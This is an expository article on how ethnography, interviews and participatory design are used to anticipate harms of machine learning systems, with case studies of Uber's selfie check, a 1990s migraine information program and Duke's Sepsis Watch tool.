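# How social science methods are used to anticipate harms in machine learning development

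## What social science offers to people who build machine learning systems

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote. Social scientists, including sociologists, anthropologists and psychologists, study how people and institutions behave. Some now work with the people who build machine learning systems, or study those systems from outside, and try to find out whom a system could hurt, and how, before it reaches the public or soon afterwards. They start from the observation that harm usually arises from a sociotechnical system, meaning a technology together with the people, rules and institutions that make it work or fail, rather than from a model alone.

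### Uber's face check

In September 2016 the ride-hailing company Uber began using selfies to check that the driver was the person it had screened. The app occasionally asks a driver for a photo, which Microsoft's face software compares with the verified picture on the account. If the two do not match, Uber blocks the driver while it investigates. Uber (2017) described how its engineers built this tool, Real-Time ID Check. They considered voice and gesture recognition as alternatives to face recognition and compared several vendors' software. They brightened the screen for drivers in the dark, moved face detection off cheap phones that could not do it, asked drivers in glasses to take them off and try again, and prompted drivers in motion to pull over first. Well over 99% of drivers had passed, and most mismatches came from unclear profile photos. Uber did not mention drivers whose faces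 change, as they can in a gender transition.

Less than two years after the launch, *Some transgender drivers are being kicked off Uber's app* (CNBC, 2018) reported that the check was locking some transgender drivers out. Janey Webb began her transition around the time she started driving for Uber, and uploaded new photos as her appearance changed so that riders would recognise her. Just before the Fourth of July in 2018, she found that her account no longer worked. She drove two hours to Uber's only support centre in Iowa, where staff told her it was a mistake, and she lost about three days' work. Uber confirmed the case and said that drivers could often resolve such problems by phone or in the app.

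A check can fail every driver who is in transition and still have an overall pass rate above 99%. If one driver in 500 were in transition and everyone else passed, the rate would be 99.8%.

Academic researchers who later interviewed workers found more problems. Elizabeth Anne Watkins, a social scientist at Princeton, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that workers under face verification at various companies had described taking the same photo over and over, waiting hours or days for a human to undo a wrongful lockout, and crouching in front of their own headlights in dark parking lots to light their faces for the camera. *Qualitative Analysis for Human Centered AI* (Papakyriakopoulos, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) reports that Uber's drivers also had to cross dangerous traffic to pull over. Uber's engineers had worked on poor light and moving cars, among other problems, but their remedies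 left part of the work, and the risk, to the driver.

Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues credit academic researchers with discovering the lockouts of transgender drivers, but the source they cite is a news story from August 2018, so journalists seem to have found them first. They say they do not know whether Uber or Microsoft did any qualitative research before the launch, or whether somebody inside foresaw the harm without any effect on the design. A few conversations with drivers might have prevented the harm if nobody foresaw it, but more research would have changed nothing by itself if somebody already had.

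### Ways of finding out

Those conversations would have produced qualitative evidence, meaning findings from observation, interviews and judgement that have not been reduced to numbers. Interviews are the easiest way to get it. Ethnography requires sustained observation of people, and conversation with them, in their own setting. An ethnographer in the passenger seat would be there when the prompt arrives, whereas an interviewer would hear about the parking lot only if the driver thought to mention it. *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise* (Oduro and Kneese, 2024) traces technology companies' use of ethnographers to the research centre Xerox PARC, which brought social scientists into product development in the late 1970s.

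In participatory design, the people who will use or be affected by a system take part in decisions about it. In ethnography, a researcher might watch drivers for a month, but the company decides what to do with the information. If the drivers had a say in the design, they could have refused to let a failed match block an account before a human had looked at the photos. The definition of public participation that Oduro and Kneese adopt includes decision-making power for the people most likely to be affected, which excludes much of what companies call consultation.

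### Where a finding enters development

Builders develop a machine learning system in stages, though they often go back and repeat some of them. First, someone chooses the problem, which at Uber was drivers sharing accounts. Builders then gather data and set a training objective, a number that training makes as low as possible. They evaluate the result, usually starting with offline evaluation, which is testing on prepared questions or data without real users. Then they release the system, deciding who gets it and what happens when it fails, and people start to use it.

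Training itself fits in one line. Out of a family of possible functions f, it picks the one that makes the average cost over the data smallest:

(1/n) × Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), summed over the n cases in the dataset D

Here xᵢ is the model's input for case i, yᵢ is the recorded outcome, and the cost function L gives the penalty for a wrong prediction. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues point out that what a researcher learns from interviews can change the input variables x, the data D or the cost function L. Their example for the input variables is a model that predicts income from past records. Including gender makes the model more accurate, but gender should play no part when a firm uses the model to choose among applicants.

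The hiring example can illustrate all three if we imagine a firm that wants a model to shortlist applicants for warehouse jobs. The firm trains the model on 300 old applications, each marked with whether a recruiter shortlisted the person. One input variable is the number of months since the applicant's last job. A sociologist interviews the recruiters and some of the applicants they rejected. She learns that recruiters see a gap of a year or more as a sign of unreliability, and that most of the applicants with such a gap had been looking after a child or a parent.

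The firm can drop the months variable from x. That alone will not do much if the start and end dates of earlier jobs stay in, because the model can infer the gap from them.

The firm looks at D, its records of past applicants. Recruiters shortlisted 80 of the 200 applicants without an employment gap (40%) and 15 of the 100 with one (15%). A model that predicts these decisions well will have learned the recruiters' habit of favoring applicants without a gap. The firm could ask recruiters to judge the old applications again with the employment dates hidden, and train the model on the new decisions.

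It can also change L, by adding a penalty for unequal treatment:

new cost = old cost + λ × |share shortlisted with a gap − share shortlisted without|

For a model that repeated past decisions, the second term is λ × |0.15 − 0.40|, or 0.25λ. λ sets how much predictive accuracy the firm will give up to shrink that difference. This is a form of statistical parity, which requires a model to select from different groups at equal rates.

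The interviews may also show that parity in shortlisting is the wrong target. Suppose warehouse supervisors later reject the carers because every shift starts at six in the morning. Equal shortlisting then only postpones the rejection, and the firm would do better to change the roster than the model. Twenty interviews can reveal how a harm comes about, but the firm has to count cases to know how common it is. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues warn against generalising from qualitative work in policy, and they admit that they give no concrete direction for putting their proposals into practice.

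### Five traps

The roster is an example of what builders miss when they define the problem as the software alone. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, call this an abstraction error. Computer scientists work by abstraction, which means defining a component by its inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. But fairness is a property of the whole arrangement in which an employer hires or a court sentences, so no component can be fair on its own. Selbst and colleagues describe five traps that follow from the error.

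- Framing: the builders leave out people or steps on which the outcome depends. In an example from *Science and Technology Studies*, a teaching text on the traps, a model advises a judge, and it is the judge's decision that has consequences, so a test of the model's output alone cannot show whether defendants get fair treatment.
- Portability: a system built for one setting goes into another. The warehouse model would be a poor guide to hiring nurses, for whom a year away may mean a lapsed licence.
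- Formalism: a formula stands in for a contested social idea. Equal shortlisting rates are one reading of fairness, and the carers turned away over the six o'clock shift would hardly accept it.
- Ripple effect: the technology changes the behaviour of the people around it. A driver who lost her Uber account after updating her photo later kept an outdated picture at DoorDash, another delivery company, for fear of losing that job too. A measure against false identities had made her identity record less accurate.
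- Solutionism: technology may be the wrong remedy altogether. Research groups applied many machine learning methods to data that social scientists had collected on families over 15 years, and still could not adequately predict outcomes such as a child's school grades or an eviction.

The traps are more useful for diagnosing problems than for designing systems. Someone who knows about the ripple effect knows that people will adapt to a new check, but still has to find out how they will adapt.

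### Three arguments for involving social scientists

People who want social scientists involved in machine learning differ on which kinds are needed. In *AI's social sciences deficit*, Sloane and Moss (2019) argue that engineers who want to build less harmful technologies need expertise from across the social sciences, explicitly including disciplines that use qualitative methods. On this view, the way to fix Uber's mistake is to bring in someone who talks to drivers.

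*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) covers a narrower subject than its title suggests. Irving and Askell, who both then worked at OpenAI, were writing about alignment, the attempt to make advanced AI systems reliably do what people want. Several alignment methods depend on human judgement. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides which is right. Whether this leads to true answers depends on human reasoning, emotion and bias, and Irving and Askell maintained that only experiments could settle such questions. Since the models of 2019 argued too poorly to take part, they proposed that people play the debaters as well as the judge. This work requires researchers experienced in running controlled experiments on people. It concerns the people whose judgements guide a model, not those on whom a company later uses it,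 so it would not have helped Janey Webb.

Another argument for using social science concerns measurement. Builders score their models on fairness, harmfulness or helpfulness, which no one can observe directly, and social scientists have long experience of defining such ideas before measuring them. Uber's figure of 99%, for example, was the share of drivers who had passed the check, but a reader could easily have taken it for the share whom the check treated correctly.

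An ethnographer, an experimental psychologist and a measurement specialist would do different work on the same project and might well disagree about what counts as evidence, so a company that has hired one of them still has reason to hire the other two.

### General-purpose models

Uber's check had one purpose and a known set of users, so a researcher in 2016 would have known whom to interview. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes essays, drafts contracts and gives advice to anyone who asks. According to Oduro and Kneese, such systems don't fit earlier ways of assessing harm, which assumed a particular use and group of people. They think qualitative work can provide a starting point, and cite researchers at the University of Washington who recorded their own use of generative AI over several months to judge how accessible it was. The researchers found subtle prejudice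 against disabled people in some of the results.

Wang, Cooper and Eby (2024) argue in *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* that OpenAI's evaluations focused on what a model might do to an individual user. OpenAI evaluated the model behind the first ChatGPT for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Before releasing GPT-4, it recruited more than 50 outside experts, who spent six months on work that included red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its faults before others do. Wang and colleagues want evaluators to ask what happens to groups and institutions. At a university, for example, they could ask which students are best placed to use ChatGPT for their homework and which are more likely to be caught, which the transcript of a single conversation cannot show. The paper recommends ethnography, participatory methods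 and large-scale quantitative analysis over longer periods. It also accepts that some effects may appear only once a system is in very wide use, which limits what even a well-staffed evaluation can find before release.

*Social Science Is Necessary for Operationalizing Socially Responsible Foundation Models* (Davies, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) makes the most systematic proposal. A foundation model is a large model that others adapt to many purposes. The paper assigns different duties to providers, who make such a model, and deployers, who build a product on it. Providers should study the biases in their training data and tell deployers about them. For example, only 19% of the biographies on Wikipedia, a common source of training data, are about women. Deployers know the application and should consult a relevant specialist. For a photo filter that slims faces or lightens skin, that is a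 social psychologist who knows the research on body image. If providers do nothing, each deployer has to correct the biases alone, and the careful ones are at a disadvantage against competitors who skip this work.

These position papers show what purely technical testing leaves out better than they show that social research fills the gap. Oduro and Kneese state that outcomes improve significantly when builders bring sociotechnical approaches into development and testing. They cite a conceptual chapter on ethics and design and two books, on search engines and on the surveillance of truckers, but none of these compares projects that had such research with projects that did not. Davies and colleagues describe a counterexample to their own optimism. Internal studies at Facebook and Instagram found that simple changes to the ranking of posts could reduce harm to teenagers' mental health, but the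 changes also lowered advertising revenue, and the company closed the research teams and never adopted the changes at scale.

### Lists of harms

A team with a launch deadline and no social scientist can at least start with a list of harms. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) provides one, compiled from 172 articles and frameworks. Two researchers independently recorded every description of harm they found, and the research team repeatedly regrouped the descriptions until they had five kinds of harm.

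| Kind of harm | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Beliefs that rank social groups, in what goes into a system or comes out of it | A search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns mostly images of Black women |
| Allocative | Unequal distribution of opportunities, money or information | Advertisers target housing ads by race, and some people see fewer homes |
| Quality of service | Worse performance for some groups | Speech recognition makes more errors for some speakers than for others |
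| Interpersonal | Damage to relations between people | Somebody uses a system to stalk or harass another person |
| Social system | Effects on society at large, such as greater inequality or instability | False information spreads widely |

A team comparing Real-Time ID Check with the table would probably have noticed the entry on quality of service, where Shelby and colleagues note that systems working from faces or voices are especially prone to fail some groups. They list extra labour among the results, and Webb's drive across Iowa is an example. Her lost wages are an allocative harm. One incident often involves several kinds of harm, and about 80% of the articles in the review described more than one kind.

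Shelby and colleagues describe most of the list's limits themselves. It draws on academic literature, so it leaves out much of what community groups have reported and reflects mainly Eurocentric views. The researchers finished recording in July 2022, four months before the release of ChatGPT. They also see a paradox, because a list frees a team from relying on whatever occurs to its members but can stop them from imagining anything that is not on it. The list doesn't identify which drivers a team should ask, and an entry such as "worse performance for some groups" becomes useful only once somebody has thought of the group.

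### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a difficulty that affects all of this work. Early in its life, a technology is easier to change, but its effects are hard to foresee. By the time the effects are visible, the technology has become hard to change because people have built their routines, contracts and investments around it.

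Uber's later efforts show how hard these harms are to fix once a system is in use. In June 2021 the company announced that transgender drivers could display their chosen names, and it advertised a form for updating names and photos. It trained about a thousand support staff. That December, *Uber blocks transgender drivers from signing up* (Los Angeles Times, 2021) described people whom Uber had still banned, over identity documents and profile photos rather than the selfie check. Monty Robinson, the driver who kept her old picture at DoorDash, had lost her Uber account about a week after she filled in the new form. Adrian Escobedo submitted his documents at least 20 times and got his account back only after the American Civil Liberties Union wrote to the company on his behalf. By then, matching faces to records involved fraud rules, appeals and support scripts, and the company's promise had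 not changed all of them.

The other half of the dilemma fits the case less well. In 2016, builders could have learned from drivers that some of them change their appearance. Much of what builders call unforeseeable may likewise be known to people they did not consult. The effect of ChatGPT on university examinations was harder to foresee because it depended on how millions of students and teachers would respond to one another. Early social research can do a good deal to uncover what people already know, but much less to predict such responses. How much it achieves therefore depends on when it begins, so the eight cases that follow are ordered from researchers who joined during design to researchers who arrived after general release.

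## Anthropologists in the design team of a 1990s medical system

In the early 1990s, a team at the University of Pittsburgh began building a computer program to explain migraine to patients. The team included computer scientists, physicians and an anthropologist, Diana Forsythe, who began fieldwork in neurology clinics while the design was still open. Yet in "New Bottles, Old Wine" (1996), Forsythe argued that the program reproduced the doctors' view of migraine, although its builders meant it to serve patients. Stanford University Press reprinted the essay in Forsythe's *Studying Those Who Study Us* (2001), four years after her death.

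Programmers wrote the program's medical facts and rules by hand, without machine learning. *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (2018), an anthropological study of the hospital tool Sepsis Watch, counts Forsythe among the critics who found such systems brittle and too limited. The case is still relevant to machine learning because in both approaches people decide whom to ask and whose knowledge counts. Cearns (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, describes algorithms in general as cultural artefacts shaped by human decisions. A reader can find such decisions in the code when the rules are written by hand, but for a trained model they are in the records used to train it. If neurologists never write down that a patient's husband hits her, a model trained on their notes cannot connect the violence to her headaches.

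### Suchman's photocopier

Forsythe drew on earlier work by Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox PARC. In the early 1980s, researchers there fitted a large photocopier with an expert help system. Users specified the job they wanted done on a screen, which then displayed instructions one at a time. Suchman filmed people using it for the first time, working in pairs so that they would talk about what they were doing. She published her analysis as *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987).

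Once the users had described their job, the help system treated the few events it could detect, such as a button press, as signs of their progress through its plan for that job. Suppose two people want five two-sided copies of an article in a bound journal. The machine cannot feed a bound journal through its rollers, so its plan has two stages: copy each page once to make a loose set, then run that set through the feeder to make the five copies. A simplified version of the exchange might go like this:

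| What the users do | What the machine detects | What happens in its plan |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for five two-sided copies from a bound original | Their choices on the screen | Stage one begins: copy each page once |
| Lay page 1 on the glass and press start, expecting five copies | The start button | It makes one copy of page 1 |
| See a single sheet come out and decide that something has gone wrong | Nothing | It displays the instruction to place a page on the glass, meaning page 2 |
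| Take this as an order to try again, lay page 1 down again and press start | The start button | It counts page 2 as copied |

The users now have two copies of page 1, while the machine has recorded pages 1 and 2 as complete, even though nothing has malfunctioned. People usually repeat an instruction because the first attempt failed, but in this plan the repetition meant "next page". A colleague standing beside the copier would have noticed the users copying the same page twice. Suchman concluded that people use plans as a rough guide and work out what to do as they go along, so a machine that relies only on the plan and a few button presses will often track their progress incorrectly.

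*Presenting Ethnography in the Requirements Process* places Suchman's study among the first uses of ethnography in system design, along with studies of police work and air traffic control. According to the paper, ethnography had been effective for criticising other methods, but software engineers were not yet convinced of its value. The ethnographers in Pittsburgh could influence a system that did not exist yet, whereas Suchman had studied people using an existing one.

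### Seventy hours in the clinics

*An intelligent interactive system for delivering individualized information to patients* (Buchanan, Moore and colleagues, 1995) is the project's own report, co-authored by Forsythe. Migraine suited the project because doctors have no laboratory test for it and depend on what patients tell them, while patients often need many visits before a drug works. Doctors also ask most of the questions in these visits, and in an earlier study of 21 medical conversations, patients asked only 9% of the 771 questions.

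By the time of the report, the fieldworkers had spent 70 hours watching consultations at seven sites around Pittsburgh. They had observed 78 neurology patients, 29 of whom had headaches, and 22 doctors, medical students and other staff. They taped 36 of the consultations. They also interviewed 12 people with migraine (eight of them women) away from the clinic for about an hour each, to hear what patients might not be telling their doctors.

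The interviews showed that patients were least interested in textbook information about the physiology of migraine and the side effects of drugs, which the team and the neurologists had expected them to want. Their most urgent question was whether the headaches meant a stroke or a brain tumour, but they seldom asked it in the consulting room. Next they wanted to know how the illness fitted with what they knew of their own bodies and lives, then what they would have to do about it, and why it was happening to them. Several said that the pain of a bad attack made them fear it would kill them, even though they had survived all the earlier ones.

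The team and the neurologists had also expected patients to know little about migraine, so they had planned a conventional tutoring program. The team dropped that plan because patients knew a great deal, though their knowledge came from their own attacks and differed in kind from the neurologists'. Buchanan and colleagues present the ranking of concerns as a hypothesis and did not know how much it varied from person to person.

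### From field notes to code

To pass their findings on, the fieldworkers went through transcripts of the tapes and marked every place where a patient wanted to know something. From these they compiled a list of 166 information needs under seven headings, such as triggers and drug treatment. Some entries were a patient's exact words, and others were rewordings of remarks not phrased as questions. The programmers could use this list directly because patients asked the program questions by choosing them from menus.

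Before seeing the doctor, the patient answered about 50 questions on a screen, and the program printed a summary for the doctor. After the visit, a staff member typed in the diagnosis and prescription. The program then generated an information sheet for that patient, with highlighted words she could click to bring up further questions.

Buchanan and colleagues tried the program on the transcript of a 36-year-old woman they call Camphor. If she clicks on "migraine" and picks "Will I have migraine my whole life?", the program looks for rules that serve a goal named ALLEVIATE-FEARS. One rule, for women who have not reached menopause, says that migraine often improves after menopause. The information sheet has already used that rule, so the program uses a longer one, which adds that attacks often become less frequent with age in both sexes. The question is one a real patient asked, and for a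 woman of 36 the answer means that her migraine may improve in about fifteen years.

Patients rarely voiced their fear of tumours, so the team decided that the software should also address it for every user. The second paragraph of Camphor's sheet explains that her normal physical examination makes a tumour or bleeding very unlikely. The first paragraph, however, describes the typical symptoms of migraine and matches them to hers. The builders meant this to reassure her that the diagnosis was right, but it puts a description of the disease, which concerned patients least, before the answer to their main worry, a tumour.

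Other findings never reached the system. The Ferguson Report's *Necessary Reading*, a 2002 newsletter article by a physician who had known Forsythe, quotes and summarizes her essay. According to this account, the fieldworkers' interviews suggested that many of the women's migraines might be related to domestic violence, and the builders systematically excluded the possibility. One screen of the program offers twelve choices for what in the patient's surroundings sets off her headaches. They include flickering lights, stuffy rooms and tight hats, but not other people. Camphor's summary lists "emotional stress" as a trigger, and her sheet describes it as hard to avoid.

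The fieldworkers did too few interviews to establish how common such violence was, so "many" is a strong word. But the design team could have added a question about the violence without knowing this, and the answers would have given the team a better idea of the rate.

### How the doctors' view became the program's

Forsythe had already spent years in artificial intelligence laboratories observing knowledge engineers, the people who question an expert and turn the answers into statements a program can use. She argued that they treated knowledge as a substance to extract from one expert's head. They rarely watched the expert at work, so they missed what he did without thinking and what depended on the people around him. James Fleck, a social scientist who studied technology, disputed in print her portrait of the engineers. AcaWiki's summary of her collected essays, *Studying Those Who Study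 Us*, describes her as "unabashedly critical" in the exchange that followed.

The Pittsburgh programmers worked in much the way she had criticised. They gathered facts about migraine through what Buchanan and colleagues call traditional knowledge acquisition, which meant questioning the project's medical expert and reading textbooks and patient literature. The fieldwork had shown that patients had knowledge of their own, but it contributed mainly questions and ways of explaining things, while doctors and medical books supplied most of the facts in the answers.

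The program also took the doctor's diagnosis as its starting point. One of its possible goals was to "make the hearer believe that the diagnosis is migraine". Camphor's sheet reads, "Do not worry. You were diagnosed as suffering from migraine." The same report quotes the neurologist Oliver Sacks on how often doctors misdiagnose the condition. If a patient doubted her diagnosis, the program would have tried to persuade her that it was correct, using the symptoms she had ticked on the screen before her appointment.

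Nobody had to favour doctors over patients for this to happen. It seems sensible to get information that patients lack from people with medical training, and a program that cannot understand free text has to limit users to questions it can answer, so each choice looked technical. The Ferguson Report describes Forsythe's view that both builders and users think of such systems as value-free tools and so overlook the assumptions about medicine they contain.

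Nobody in the meetings objected either. The team had two physicians from the migraine clinic and no nurses, although the nurses spent more time with patients and had more experience of teaching them. Four other members of the team had migraine. They told Forsythe privately about the pain and fear of their attacks and how little medicine had helped, but in meetings they spoke only as professionals and let the two physicians, neither of whom had migraine, describe what patients knew and wanted. Patients supplied the data and later tried out the prototype, but nobody took part in the decisions as a patient, so the project used ethnography without participatory design.

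The pilot test was unlikely to reveal what the program was missing. Sixteen people with headaches used both parts of the program, three of them around a visit to a neurologist. All sixteen liked the explanations, fifteen learned something new, and nine thought the information would help them manage their headaches better. They gave these opinions right after using the program, and there was no comparison group that received, say, a good leaflet. The most telling result was that six of the sixteen, when asked about gaps, said their doctor needed to know something about their headaches that the computer had not asked. Buchanan and colleagues don't report what those six people thought the doctor needed to know.

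### Other explanations

Perhaps the team ran out of time and money. The testers' main complaint was that the program had nothing on the particular drugs they were taking, which no one would attribute to medical ideology. *Designing computer-based frameworks that facilitate doctor–patient collaboration* (Buchanan, Carenini and colleagues, 1998) still described the system as only partly implemented. But a shortage of time and money does not explain the missing question about violence very well, since the program already had 104 questions and adding one more would have taken little work. Dealing with the answer would have taken more, because the doctor received a printed summary, the full answers went into the patient's chart, and the builders expected families to use the program too. Somebody would have had to decide who could see a "yes" and what the clinic would then do. A careful team could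 have left the question out for that reason alone.

Another possibility is that the division of labour was at fault. The fieldworkers wrote lists and the programmers wrote rules, so a finding that could not become a menu item had no obvious place in the system. One remedy is to have the same people do both jobs. Simonsen and Kensing (1997) were computer scientists who used an ethnographic approach in their own design practice. Bossen's *Ethnography in design* describes a software firm with little experience of health care that used a ready-made ethnographic toolkit when it started on a hospital system in 2001. Forsythe distrusted such borrowing because, in her experience, untrained ethnographers tended to overlook things that anthropologists consider important. A programmer doing the fieldwork might never notice the bruises in the first place.

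Buchanan and colleagues ruled out typed questions because no program at the time could reliably interpret them, and because even a program that could interpret any question would be unable to answer many of them. A present-day language model could remove the first obstacle by letting a patient describe her headaches, and any violence, in her own words. Somebody would still have to decide beforehand how the model should respond to a patient's account of being beaten.

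The programming methods and the division of labour explain much of what was lost, but they explain less of what happened in the meetings. Neither kept nurses off the team or stopped four people with migraine from contradicting the physicians. Authority seems a better explanation there, but the evidence for it is the weakest, because it rests on Forsythe's own observation of colleagues on a team she belonged to and criticised. She also co-wrote the 1995 report, which concludes that ethnography can effectively inform the design of such a system.

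Later accounts of the project gave less space to the fieldwork. Buchanan and colleagues mention two of its findings in the introduction to their 1998 paper and describe the ethnography in a footnote, where they say they have not emphasised it. They still say that building such tools requires first finding out what patients and doctors want to know. Their paper was about the software, so the footnote is weak evidence that they had stopped valuing the fieldwork.

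If Forsythe's account is even roughly right, this single case refutes the idea that bringing in anthropologists early is enough. It cannot show how often early research fails, or how the program would have turned out without her, since nobody built a second version for comparison. The best clue to how it would have turned out is the plan that her fieldwork replaced. People with migraine wanted to know whether they were going to die, but without the fieldwork the team would probably have built a tutor that taught them the physiology of migraine.

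## Fieldwork before the launch of a sepsis warning tool at Duke

On 5 November 2018, nurses at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina began using Sepsis Watch, a machine learning tool that warns when an emergency patient may be developing sepsis. Its design team included nurses, unlike the Pittsburgh migraine system's. According to *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* (WIRED, 2020), the developers still expected problems they could not foresee once the tool entered a busy hospital, so they asked Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist at the research institute Data & Society, for help. Elish began fieldwork while they were still developing the tool. She had separate funding, though she later co-wrote two papers with the team.

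### From medical record to coloured card

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages tissue and can shut down organs within hours. About 1.5 million people in the United States develop it each year, and about 250,000 die. Doctors usually follow a standard "bundle" of tests and antibiotics once they have recognised sepsis, but recognising it is harder because it has "no clear time of onset and no single diagnostic biomarker", as Mark Sendak, one of the project's leaders, told Duke Health. Laboratories update blood cultures only about every 24 hours. When specialists from across the country reviewed the same cases, they often disagreed about who had sepsis, and one clinician told Elish that the diagnosis often depends on "gut instinct".

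The disagreement was also a problem for the programmers, because a model learns from cases already labelled. Duke's clinicians settled on a definition that a computer could check against medical records, in line with the measure the US government uses to assess hospitals. The model therefore predicts who will meet Duke's definition, and a doctor elsewhere might use a different one. The team trained the model on 80% of the records from 51,697 admissions over 18 months and kept the rest for testing.

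*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how the finished tool sorts patients. Every five minutes, the tool collects new vital signs, laboratory results and medications from the hospital's record system and applies fixed rules to check whether each patient already meets the definition of sepsis. Those who do appear on a tablet as black cards. Every hour, a neural network that can process sequences of measurements estimates the chance, from 0 to 1, that each patient will meet the definition within the next four hours. It uses the patient's record so far, along with unchanging facts such as earlier illnesses. Patients above 0.6 get a red card for high risk, and the others get orange or yellow ones.

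The researchers had also devised a statistical method for estimating values such as a patient's blood pressure between irregular readings. They left it out of the first live version because the network did almost as well without it and the engineering was simpler.

One in five patients with a red card went on to meet the definition of sepsis. On an average day, about seven patients were at high risk and 14 already met the criteria, so the nurses had 21 patients to phone about. Five or six of those calls were false warnings. The rapid response nurses, who look after deteriorating patients throughout the hospital, phoned the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient in the emergency department. If the doctor agreed that the patient had sepsis, the nurse used the app to track whether staff completed the bundle.

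### Trust, evidence and authority

For *The Stakes of Uncertainty*, Elish drew on about 20 hours of interviews with technologists, clinicians and administrators, and about 15 hours of observation in the emergency department and the cardiac intensive care unit. She grouped her findings under trust, evidence and authority.

The staff had good reason to distrust a new warning system. An earlier one at Duke, meant to identify patients who were getting worse, had sent so many alerts that nurses dismissed 63.4% of them. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) puts the share of cancelled notifications at 86% and adds that for some patients the alert popped up more than 100 times a day. Neither account explains the difference, but either figure indicates alarm fatigue, in which people who receive too many warnings stop attending to any of them. A doctor explained to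 Elish that adjusting the alert threshold cannot eliminate the problem, because staff will ignore the alerts if it is too low and the tool will miss patients who need help if it is too high.

Trust also depended on people who would never use the app. The hospital's computing department had to connect it to the record system, and the machine learning researchers seem to have underestimated how long that would take. The developers had to avoid giving any of these groups the impression that outsiders were telling them how to do their jobs.

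Elish found that statistics persuaded administrators, but doctors and nurses on the wards found individual cases more convincing because they could recognise a mistake they might have made themselves. A tool could therefore do well in every test and still fail to convince the people who were supposed to act on it.

The model could not give reasons for its scores. The developers thought this was acceptable for sepsis because doctors treat it in much the same way whatever the cause, and researchers do not fully understand the causes. The argument would have been weaker for cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, because treatment depends on the cause. Elish also recounts a well-known objection to trusting accurate models. Researchers elsewhere had built a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than those without it. The prediction matched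 the records, but only because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A doctor who sent them home because of the low score would have put them in danger. Such errors are easier to find when a model's reasoning is visible, even if most users never examine it.

Authority was the third subject. One physician said doctors feared "robot-based medicine" and that it was better to talk to colleagues about "predictive analytics" than about machine learning. Others worried that nurses would have to interpret scores without training. Doctors might refuse to cooperate if they felt a machine was overruling them, and nurses would receive those refusals by phone.

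The developers already knew much of this. Elish writes that all the team's leaders knew that nobody would use a tool they did not trust, and several had experienced the earlier alert system. In her fieldwork, she recorded and organized what the people around the project feared, but she could not yet observe how they would behave once the calls began.

### The nurses' repair work

Before the launch, rapid response nurses worked in a different part of the hospital from emergency doctors and had little contact with them. After it, they were supposed to call senior doctors about patients only the doctors had seen. Hao (2020) reports in *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* that one nurse recalled thinking, "Are you kidding me?" The developers had anticipated some of this difficulty and spent nearly a dozen hours a week in the month before the launch getting the two groups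 to talk to each other. Even so, a nurse remembered doctors asking in the early days whether the call had to do with a lawsuit, because they feared being sued if they decided against treatment and the patient then developed sepsis.

Elish continued her fieldwork after the launch and published the results with Elizabeth Anne Watkins in *Repairing Innovation* (2020). They argue that a new technology breaks working relationships as well as routines, and that people have to repair them before the technology can function. At Duke, nurses did most of this "repair work," and much of it was invisible to anyone who looked only at the software.

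When a red card appeared, nurses read the patient's record before phoning the doctor, so that they could answer the doctor's questions. The designers had left this step out, and adding it was the most useful fix. A separate team from Duke interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors between January and April 2019. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, report that nurses also grouped patients from the same area of the department into a single call, avoided ringing just before a change of shift, and began by asking how the doctor was, to judge whether it was a bad moment. Head nurses held pizza parties to win over their own colleagues.

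Some of the repairs worked against the tool's purpose. The model's advantage was that it could warn early, but nurses who felt uneasy about a warning with little evidence behind it waited for more information to appear in the record before they called. Hao writes that the nurses made only one call a day about all the high-risk patients. Sandhu and colleagues describe a grouping by area, which is more plausible, since a daily call would come too late for most patients if the forecast covers only four hours.

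The nurses could not explain the scores either, and people made up their own explanations. One nurse believed that the software searched the records for keywords, which it does not do. A nurse who believed this might dismiss a correct warning because the record contained no suspicious word. A doctor told colleagues to trust the software because it was probably smarter than they were, which could lead them to treat a patient who did not have sepsis. Sendak told WIRED that findings like these were more worrying than he had expected.

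The emergency doctors were less enthusiastic than the nurses. They said they thought about sepsis all the time anyway and each call interrupted them. One offered to bet that whenever he or she ordered blood cultures, a Sepsis Watch call would come an hour later. The designers had indeed included clinicians' own actions, such as giving antibiotics or ordering certain tests, among the model's inputs because this made the predictions more accurate. But when the predicted risk rises because a doctor suspects an infection, that doctor learns little from it.

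### Where the design choices came from

The papers by the Duke teams give the origin of most of the important decisions.

| Choice | Stage | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses screen the warnings and phone doctors | Design | Clinicians' experience of the earlier alerts |
| The app follows treatment as well as risk | Design | Clinicians' view that staff more often failed to follow up sepsis than to detect it |
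| Use begins in the emergency department | Design | Analysis of Duke's own records |
| Threshold for a red card | Three-month silent test | Clinicians' review of cases, and a limit of four high-risk alerts an hour |
| Staff receive reports on individual patients they treated | Planned during the pilot | Elish's early fieldwork, according to the team |
| Nurses need not call if a doctor has started treatment or clearly ruled out sepsis | After launch | Interviews by Sandhu and colleagues |
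| New training and documentation | After launch | Feedback from nurses |

Only the reports on individual patients can be traced to the fieldwork before the launch, and even that link is uncertain. *Real-World Integration* credits the idea to the study of trust, evidence and authority, but Elish had credited the team with the insight that different things persuade managers and clinicians. The reports were also slow to arrive, since the paper still describes them in the future tense. In early 2019 several doctors were asking the interviewers for news of the cases that Sepsis Watch had caught and they themselves had missed.

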